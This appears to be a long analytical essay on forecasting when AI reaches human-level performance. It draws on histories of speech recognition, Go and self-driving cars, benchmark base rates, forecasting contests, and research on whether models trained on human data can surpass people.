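Progress does seem to have stalled, but only after 2004. DARPA's programme ended that year, and NIST then tested systems only on recordings of meetings. Saon and colleagues describe 2004 as the height of the older technology and credit the next large gains to deep neural networks, which Microsoft researchers applied to Switchboard in 2011. The stall would therefore have lasted about seven years. It's hard to tell how much systems improved in that time, because there was no longer a regular official test on phone conversations.

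Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* called Fortner's essay "provocative, yet poorly informed". It compared his argument to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. The comparison is a fair defence of the technology's usefulness, but it doesn't address whether accuracy would ever reach human level.

### The same recordings, a different method

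The older systems used fairly simple statistical distributions to match short slices of audio with the sounds of English. Deep neural networks did this much better. By 2015, several groups had reached error rates of 12% to 14% with much simpler systems than those of 2004, and IBM had reached 8.0%.

IBM trained its system on about as much speech in 2017 (1,975 hours) as in 2004 (about 2,100 hours). *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that IBM's error rate on the 2003 test still fell from 16.1% to about 8%. This improvement therefore came from new methods and the computing power to run them, whereas more data had produced much of the last improvement before the stall. One network in the 2017 system took about 80 days to train on graphics processors.

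Fortner was partly right, since the methods he knew seem to have been near their limit. But a better statistical method replaced them, and it didn't have to understand language first.

Many experts hadn't expected this either. In a comment on the Language Log post *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), the linguist Geoffrey Pullum said that in the 1980s he had thought the problem would take forty or fifty years, and that he would have bet against seeing it solved. Another commenter remembered a 1996 job interview at BBN, a leading speech laboratory, where the engineers almost laughed at the idea of using neural networks.

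Extrapolation worked better after the stall. In May 2015, Saon and colleagues extended the historical trend and predicted that machines would reach human accuracy on Switchboard within ten years. They thought reaching it would probably take several orders of magnitude more training data. Microsoft announced parity 17 months later, with a system trained on about 2,000 hours of speech.

### Did Microsoft match human transcribers?

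Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured human accuracy themselves. The usual estimate of human error, 4%, came from a "personal communication" with no published data. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription service every week, so one week the team added the test calls without comment. One transcriber typed each call from scratch and a second corrected the result.

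Human transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on the Switchboard test, and Microsoft's system got 5.8% wrong. The test has about 21,400 words, so the system got roughly 21 fewer wrong. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) found no statistically significant difference between the two.

IBM then measured human accuracy again, with more effort. It hired three transcribers with good records, taught them the conventions of the official transcripts and had a fourth person check their work. Stolcke and Droppo estimate that this took 12 to 18 rounds of listening in all. Both companies also used CallHome, a set of more casual calls between friends and relatives.

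| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| People, routine work (Microsoft) | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| People, best of three after checking (IBM) | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On both the Switchboard and CallHome calls, IBM's system beat Microsoft's transcribers but lost to IBM's own. Saon and colleagues concluded that nobody had reached human parity on Switchboard yet, and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". I see no reason to call either human figure wrong, since Microsoft's describes ordinary professional work and IBM's is closer to the best people can do.

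IBM's estimate slightly overstates human accuracy, because IBM chose the best of three transcribers after seeing their scores. The three transcribers' average error rate was 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome.

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so systems could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this with the other four speakers. Microsoft's system had a higher error rate on them (7.5% against 5.9%), but so did the human transcribers (7.7% against 6.0%), who had not been trained on any of the speakers. Those four were probably harder to understand, although four speakers are too few to be sure.

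In August 2017, Microsoft reported that it had cut its transcription error rate by about 12% in a year, to 5.1%, the same as IBM's best human transcriber.

Some of the remaining errors came from how the systems were scored. The official transcripts contained mistakes, and a script had expanded every contraction, so "I'm" became "I am" regardless of which the speaker had said. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the transcripts and made the scoring rules more lenient. The error rate of IBM's record-holding system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, although the system hadn't changed.

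Under the new rules, two professional transcription services scored 4.3% and 4.8%, so IBM's system was well ahead, but its developers had tuned it on this test. Four commercial speech recognition services, which are closer to what customers use, ranged from 4.5% to 9.7%, so in 2022 the best of them was about level with the professionals.

### Noise and accents

Most Switchboard callers were native speakers of American English with little noise in the background. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) argued that Switchboard results alone can't establish human-level performance, just as a few trips through a single town, in sunshine and on empty roads, can't show that a self-driving car matches human drivers. *Is AI at human parity yet?* (Beaver, 2022) cited average error rates of 32% to 59% for non-native speakers on commercial services.

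Recent systems are much more accurate in some kinds of noise. For *Too Good to Be True* (2026), de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences, some of them with background noise. The listeners got 95.1% of the words right in clean recordings and 85.6% in noisy ones. Parakeet, an openly available model, got 97.0% and 95.0%, so in noise it made about a third as many mistakes as the listeners. The listeners came from varied backgrounds, and professional transcribers might have done better.

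People still seem to transcribe American religious radio more accurately than machines do. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14%, while two human transcribers differed on only 2.57% of the words. Results can also depend on which system people are compared with. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people had to identify number plates in degraded radio messages. They always did better than Google's system, but a system built on OpenAI's Whisper beat them when the audio used one type of compression and the interruptions were short.

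Distant microphones and unfamiliar accents remain difficult:

- Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, tested 15 leading open systems on simulated rooms. The average error rate was 4.4% with a close microphone and 41.3% with a distant one in heavy noise, where even the best system got 28.4% of the words wrong.
- Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, tested 12 open systems on 14 accents. Average error rates ranged from 6.2% for Australian speakers to 14.8% for Singaporean ones.
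- *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) found an error rate of 6.0% for British accents in clean recordings, and 28.6% when several kinds of interference came together.

These numbers measure how much worse machines get, but not how far they are behind people, who also mishear words in a noisy room. Measuring that gap would require testing people on the same recordings.

### Go

In the board game Go, two players compete to surround territory with stones. A weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the number needed for an even contest roughly measures the gap in skill. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first Go program to 1968 and thinks programs had passed human beginners by 1987. The programs were still weak in 1998, when Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best 29 extra stones and won.

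Programmers had struggled to write rules for judging who was ahead in the middle of a Go game. In 2006, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone avoided the problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. The program tries a move, plays many fast, partly random games from there to the end, and counts the wins. It then spends more time on the moves that win most often.

In Go, the gap narrowed quickly at first. A program given a nine-stone head start beat a professional in 2008, and another won with four stones in 2012. A straight line through these results reaches zero in early 2015. But in the best-known exhibition games of 2013 and 2014, the winning programs still had four stones. In 2014, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom told *Wired* that it might take another ten years to beat a top professional without a handicap.

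It took less than two years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. AlphaGo still used tree search, but it added neural networks that had learned from about 30 million positions in human games and from games against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo also used far more computing power than earlier programs.

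Extending the straight line from 2008 to 2012 therefore gave a more accurate forecast than the one made by the expert who had invented the method. That was at least partly luck, because the line was based on two exhibition games and didn't account for the neural networks that led to the breakthrough.

AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a newer version could beat the one that played Ke in 89 of 100 games, as Grace notes. Programs have stayed ahead of people since, but not against every strategy. In 2022, researchers found a way to trick KataGo, one of the strongest programs, into losing large groups of stones, and an amateur later used the trick to win 14 of 15 games.

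### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars also improved quickly at first. In DARPA's 2004 desert race, no vehicle completed more than about 7 of the 142 miles, but five vehicles finished a 132-mile course the following year. The usual measure on public roads was miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is a test driver taking over or the software handing back control. Google's project, later renamed Waymo, reported about 1,200 miles per disengagement in California for 2015 and about 5,100 for 2016.

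Several companies set dates for launching self-driving cars, and all of them missed. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. General Motors planned a robotaxi service for 2019 and Ford planned one for 2021. Tesla's Elon Musk predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

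Waymo's miles per disengagement rose only to about 5,600 in 2017. They reached about 30,000 in 2020, then fell to about 8,000 in 2021. That drop presumably overstates any decline in the cars themselves, because companies decide which disengagements they have to report, and a car needs more help when it moves from quiet suburbs to the middle of San Francisco. The statistic also doesn't measure a gap with people, because human drivers have no disengagements.

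Rare situations explain much of the delay in self-driving cars. Early progress is fast because the common problems cause the most failures and are the easiest to find. Suppose a car can't yet handle 10 situations that each come up once in 1,000 miles, 100 that each come up once in 100,000 miles, and 1,000 that each come up once in 10 million miles. It will fail about 11,100 times per million miles. Fixing the 10 most common problems cuts that to 1,100, a 90% improvement. Cutting failures by about another 90% takes 100 more fixes. The remaining 1,000 problems are hard to find because a test car meets each one only once in 10 million miles.

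By October 2022, Ford had given up on its self-driving company, Argo AI, and *Bloomberg Businessweek* had declared that self-driving cars were going nowhere after $100 billion of investment. Waymo then expanded, going from about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. Its progress came from better machine learning, more driving data and large-scale simulation, rather than a single breakthrough like AlphaGo. Waymo also made the task easier by operating only in areas it had mapped in detail and having remote staff advise cars that got stuck.

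Waymo has published the main safety comparisons itself. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million driverless miles, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Over 127 million miles up to September 2025, Waymo reports a rate of serious-injury crashes about 90% below that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, and it had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. But companies must report crashes to the US government, so outsiders can check much of the data, and errors in the human estimate would have to be very large to cancel a 90% difference.

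Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would average only about 1.5 in 127 million. Even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. The results also apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where they drive, and don't show that a car could replace a human driver on every road and in all weather.

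### What a flat curve can tell a forecaster

AI stalled short of human level for about seven years in speech recognition and two or three in Go. For self-driving cars, the length of the stall depends on whether one counts from the missed launch dates or from a disengagement statistic that never measured the gap between the cars and human drivers. New methods and much more computing power ended the stalls in speech recognition and Go. A mixture of methods, data and a narrower task got self-driving cars onto the road.

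Slow progress was no better a guide to the outcome than fast progress. Forecasts made during fast progress were usually too early. Extending the trend in Switchboard results put human parity 13 years before Microsoft claimed it, and carmakers missed their launch dates for self-driving cars by years, though the trend in Go was less than a year off. Forecasts made during slow progress were too pessimistic. Fortner dismissed the prospect of further progress in speech recognition a year before neural networks restarted it, and Coulom estimated that Go would take another ten years when it took less than two.

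These cases are well known because progress resumed, so they don't show that every stall in AI ends. But some of what ended them was visible beforehand to people who looked beyond the scores. Neural networks were already an option for speech in 1996, though BBN's engineers found the idea funny. By 2012, two years before Coulom made his forecast about Go, neural networks had transformed image recognition. When scores stop improving, a forecaster can ask whether anyone is still funding and measuring the work, and whether a method that has succeeded on a similar problem is still untried on this one.

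## How often has AI reached human level once it came near?

A forecaster needs a base rate, which here is the share of tasks on which AI reached human level after coming near it. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks on which AI came near, so we have to estimate the base rate from partial lists, each with its own bias.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, adds poker to the tasks studied.

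| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner to best human | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner to best human | Over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Limit Texas hold'em poker | Better than average to unbeatable | 18 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The chess figure uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, the level of a beginner, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851.

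Both dates are debatable. The first comes from a graph whose data AI Impacts couldn't trace, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 around 1950. The second could be 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, though winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. Depending on the dates chosen, the crossing took 40 to 56 years. For most of that time, programs were far below the top players. At the average pace of about 43 points a year, the last 200 points would have taken less than five years.

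The ImageNet figure is precise but depends on very few people. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the untrained human level is the median score of five people, who labelled 74% to 89% of the images correctly. The trained level is the score of one person, who had an error rate of 5.1% after practising on several hundred images. AI passed the untrained level in 2012 and the trained level in 2015. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as the level of an average human and calls AI superhuman only when it makes half as many errors, which happened in 2017.

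The 18-year figure for poker has the same problem. It runs to 2015, when a program arrived that nobody could beat, which is a much higher standard than beating the best players. Polaris, a program from 2007, beat a team of six professionals, and ending the count at that win would make the crossing about ten years.

These times therefore differ partly because the human ranges differ. They also can't show how often AI fails to cross the human range, because a task on which AI had stayed at beginner level for 50 years would have no crossing time. Apart from ImageNet, AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists only chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and diagnosing an eye disease, and AI had already passed every human player in the board games.

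### Benchmarks with a human score

For recent benchmarks, the AI Index from Stanford HAI is a better source, because it includes tests that AI had not passed. Its 2026 edition gives both a human score and a best AI score for these eight:

| Benchmark | Task | People | Best AI | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 81.2% | 93.0% | 11.8 |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about very long texts | 53.7% | 57.7% | 4.0 |
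| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 88.6% | 88.2% | −0.4 |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 78.2% | 74.3% | −3.9 |
| OSWorld | Tasks in ordinary software | 72.4% | 66.3% | −6.1 |
| Video-MMMU | Learning from educational videos | 74.4% | 66.0% | −8.4 |
| GAIA | Errands for a general assistant | 92% | 74.5% | −17.5 |
| ClockBench | Reading analogue clocks | 90.1% | 50.1% | −40.0 |

Stanford HAI adds that AI has met or passed the human score on ImageNet, the language test SuperGLUE and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. That makes five of the eleven tests on which AI has reached the human score. OSWorld is a sixth, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* corrected the best 2025 score on it from 66.3% to 72.6%, just above the students' score.

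AI improved quickly on some of these tests. GPQA appeared in November 2023, and OpenAI's o3 beat the human experts about a year later. On WebArena, AI's score rose from 15% in 2023 to within four points of the human score in early 2026. On GAIA, it rose from about 20% to 74.5% in eight months of 2025.

The count depends on which people AI is compared with and how much time they get. The MMMU figure is for the best human expert, so AI must have passed a typical expert earlier. The experts on LongBench v2 had a 15-minute limit and might have stayed ahead with more time. Some of the remaining gaps may also be out of date. The Video-MMMU results include none of the leading American models of 2025, and the best score comes from a model with only 8 billion parameters.

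The gap in clock reading looks more substantial. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. Robots are even further behind. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of household chores, the best team's robot fully completed 12.4% of the tasks. Stanford HAI gives no human score for this benchmark, so it isn't included in the count, although most people could presumably do nearly all the chores.

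### The ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of tests whose designers replace each version when AI catches up. In the first version, from 2019, the test taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid being turned into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Most people find this easy.

The second version came out in 2025 with more complex puzzles. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it that May, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues report in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% by February 2026, according to Stanford HAI. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the organisers' results as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

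The third version replaced the grids with small games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. They score higher if they solve a game in fewer actions.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high |
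| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reports the March score, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the spring one. Six months after the launch, AI had solved most of the test, although a line drawn through those two scores would have predicted no progress.

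The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the dispute is over the official setup, in which OpenAI's model lost its private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that the company trains and sells its models to work with that reasoning intact and with summaries of long conversations. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, now publishes results for both the official setup and the adapted one. The official setup is better for comparing models because they all get the same interface. The adapted one seems fairer for comparing models with people, since the human players could remember their thoughts between moves.

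The human baseline is unusually well documented. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers didn't select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Excluding players who gave up makes the baseline harder for AI to match. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra still needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI.

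People still cost less. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, while people received about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. The same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

ARC Prize designs each version of its test to measure what AI still lacks, so every version starts with a large gap. AI has closed the gap on one version after another, but each time the designers could still find puzzles that ordinary people solved and AI didn't. The first version lasted about six years before it was replaced. The best score on the second rose from 3% to over 80% in nine months, and the best score on the third rose from under 1% to over 60% in about six months. Designers may still be able to find such puzzles, but the puzzles now last a much shorter time.

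### Forecasters against the trend

A base rate is useful only if it improves forecasts, and several groups have published predictions that can be checked. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each of the next four Junes. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results. When the contest began, the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025. AI reached 50.3% in June 2022, about the score they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the best score was about 68%.

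The forecasters underestimated AI's progress on some tasks, but they overestimated how quickly it would improve at recognising images that someone had altered to fool it.

The size of the error on MATH depends heavily on timing. The 50.3% came from one system, Minerva, whose developers published it on the day the forecasts fell due. A day earlier, the best score was about 7%, and the forecasts would have been slightly too optimistic. The forecasters also had almost no trend to extend, since few models had been tested on MATH. A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at other benchmarks instead. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

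In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scores his own forecasts for June 2023. He had combined past trends with estimates of how much specific improvements, such as larger models, would add. The MATH result, 69.6%, was slightly below his median forecast, and the MMLU result was somewhat above his median. The contest's professional forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt's method worked well here, but this is evidence from only two benchmarks.

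The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
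| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress. But the same kind of language model raised all these scores, so the four surprises are closer to one or two independent ones.

Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend. This does not strongly support extrapolation, because they also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, which would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities in fields such as energy and weapons. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

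A survey for 2025 went better. The website AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, many of whom worked in AI and expected very fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
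| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench is the level of human experts. The forecasters correctly predicted that AI would pass that level within the year, although the final result covers only five of the seven tasks. Some forecasters who underestimated scores on Cybench had stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. On SWE-bench Verified, some overestimated and had expected scores to rise quickly, as in the steep part of an S-curve.

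AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the same respondents' median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030. It says their roughly accurate benchmark predictions would "naively indicate" that AI is on track for that date. But respondents who expected such AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about equally well, so accuracy on the benchmarks gives no reason to prefer the earlier date.

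Forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low again. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls that in January the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She predicted 24 hours because she suspected progress was speeding up. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by early March her forecast already seemed clearly too low. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about a working week, so her judgement-based forecast was closer than the long-run trend but still too low.

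Even forecasters known for expecting rapid progress have revised their estimates toward faster progress. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its two main forecasters' estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for one and 4.5 for the other.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel made between 20 April and 11 May. The longest 80% time horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

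The panel also made a forecast that can soon be used to compare judgement with extrapolation. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 131 days, as the 50% horizon had done, it would reach eight hours in early November 2026.

### Which tests get counted

Suppose there are 100 benchmarks with a human score, and AI passes 60 of them within five years. If people keep following those 60 but lose interest in 30 of the other 40, the success rate will appear to be 60 out of 70, or 86%. If designers instead retire 40 of the 60 as too easy and keep all the unsolved ones, it will appear to be 20 out of 60, or 33%. Real benchmarks are dropped for both reasons.

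AI's successes stay on record because they make news and because histories of "crossing the human range" cover only tasks where AI crossed it. Stalls can disappear from the record, as the one in speech recognition did once NIST stopped testing phone conversations. Companies also choose which results to announce, though they don't always hide the awkward ones. Many forecasters in the 2025 survey thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench because the scores might alarm people, which is one reason their forecasts were too low.

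New tests, on the other hand, make AI look worse. Designers want tests that current models fail, so AI has mastered few of the benchmarks in use at any time. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is meant to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. Even so, AI's best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year.

The choice of subject matters more than either of these. Researchers prefer tasks that a computer can mark and where they expect some progress within a few years. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were too far beyond AI. That critic was wrong, but researchers who take such advice will build fewer tests of what AI does worst. Stanford HAI finds that tests of physical work and of cooperation with people remain underdeveloped, because conditions vary and there are many acceptable ways to do the job.

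This bias does little harm to a forecast about another test of the same kind. Of the eleven benchmarks counted above, AI has passed six, and I know of no evidence that it has got stuck just short of people on any of the others. A simple formula for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every success rate as equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n finished cases, the chance of another success is

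(s + 1) / (n + 2)

By Laplace's rule of succession, six successes and no failures give a 7/8 chance, or 88%, that the next case will also succeed. The six aren't independent, since the same few companies and methods produced most of them. If they count as only two independent cases, the chance falls to 3/4. Either way, when AI is within a few points of people on a test that computers can mark and developers care about, a sensible default is to expect AI to overtake them, probably within a year or two.

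There are no cases to put into the formula for work that nobody has turned into such a test, including household chores done by robots. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work, but AI still falls short of the professionals on most of its projects.

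## Is there a reason for AI progress to stop at or below human level?

Extending a trend is safer when forecasters know what causes it and whether that cause could run out. In running, women stopped gaining on men because part of the gap came from physical differences that better opportunities couldn't remove. People have proposed several similar limits for AI. The most intuitive is that AI can't become better than people because it learns from them.

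### Learning from weaker players

Language models first learn to predict the next word of human text, a stage called pretraining. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do, mistakes included, so its skill might level off near theirs.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by training three small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models learned to predict each move from the earlier ones, without being shown a board or told the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, which was better than anyone whose games they had seen.

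They managed this by a kind of majority vote. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, while the rest split evenly between three mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies will play the best move 40% of the time. But if it always picks the most common move, it will play the best one every time, because only 20% of players make each mistake.

Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts for human players. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the best move's probability in the example from 40% to 57%. Near 0, it almost always plays the most common move. Zhang and colleagues proved that at a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly imitates equally represented players can't outperform the best of them, because its average result is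 the average of theirs. Their chess models surpassed the players only at low temperatures.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised one model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder, and the vote removes many of these blunders.

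The vote works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model that picks the most common move will fall for it every time, so it will do worse than the players. This may be why the third model failed to surpass its 1500-rated players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players' moves did vary less, although the researchers could check this only in common positions, mostly near the start and end of games.

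A rating of 1500 is still amateur level, and Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. Averaging seems able to make AI better than the typical person it learns from, but only until it is limited by the mistakes those people share.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two ways a model can avoid mistakes that most people share. One relies on people writing mostly about what they know. If most text about contract law comes from lawyers, a model can learn the right answer to a legal question even though most people would get it wrong. The other is to combine knowledge spread across different people. If one writer knows which city a company is in and another knows who its mayor is, a model that has read both can name the mayor of the company's city, even if neither writer could.

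Abreu and colleagues also measured how much averaging can improve on individual experts. They invented facts about fictional people and places, then trained a small language model on the writing of 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of the facts. The model correctly answered over 80% of the questions about these facts. But the experts' mistakes were random by design, and the model would have learned less from real people who shared misconceptions.

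### Learning from results

AI can learn from its own attempts as well as from human examples. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever succeeded. A computer can check whether a program runs correctly or who won a game of Go, even if no person could have written that program or played that well. AlphaGo became stronger than the people whose games it learned from, partly by playing against itself.

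Data that Anthropic and OpenAI released in late 2026 help to separate this kind of learning from imitation. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

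| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used far more reinforcement learning for o1 and o3 than for GPT-4o. The three models predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but still scores 12 points below o3. Even if the models had stopped getting better at predicting text, they would have kept getting more capable.

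This reply is strongest for tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time companies began to use more reinforcement learning, but one of its four measures, based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions. If so, the benefits of reinforcement learning depend on what companies train their models to do, and AI may improve more slowly at work that is hard to check. Progress on such work needn't stop, however, since scores on the Remote Labor Index, which human evaluators grade, have also risen steeply.

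### A floor under the error

Another argument for a limit comes from a formula that researchers use to describe the effect of computing power:

L(C) = L0 + a × C^−b

L is the model's error, C is the amount of computation used to train it, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from past results. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the error falls towards L0 but never below it. Researchers call L0 the irreducible error.

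Suppose that L0 is 5%, the error is now 25%, and b is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in computation then halves the part of the error above 5%, so the total falls to 15%, 10%, 7.5% and 6.25%. If people make mistakes 8% of the time, AI makes fewer mistakes than people after the third increase, but if their error rate is 3%, AI never catches up. The formula allows either outcome, depending on whether L0 is below or above the human error rate.

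L0 can be above the human error rate if people have information that the AI lacks. A transcriber who can see the speakers' faces may understand words that nobody could make out from the sound alone. L0 can also be below the human rate, because people make mistakes when they are tired or bored. Some of the error that looks irreducible comes from the test itself. On Switchboard, for example, correcting the transcripts and scoring more leniently nearly halved the error rate of an unchanged system.

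Much of the irreducible error in text prediction comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. People face the same limit, since nobody can know whether the next sentence of a story will begin with "She" or "Then". This limit on prediction doesn't limit skill either. A model can't perfectly predict an amateur's next chess move, because amateurs choose different moves in the same position, but Zhang and colleagues' models still played better than the amateurs they learned from.

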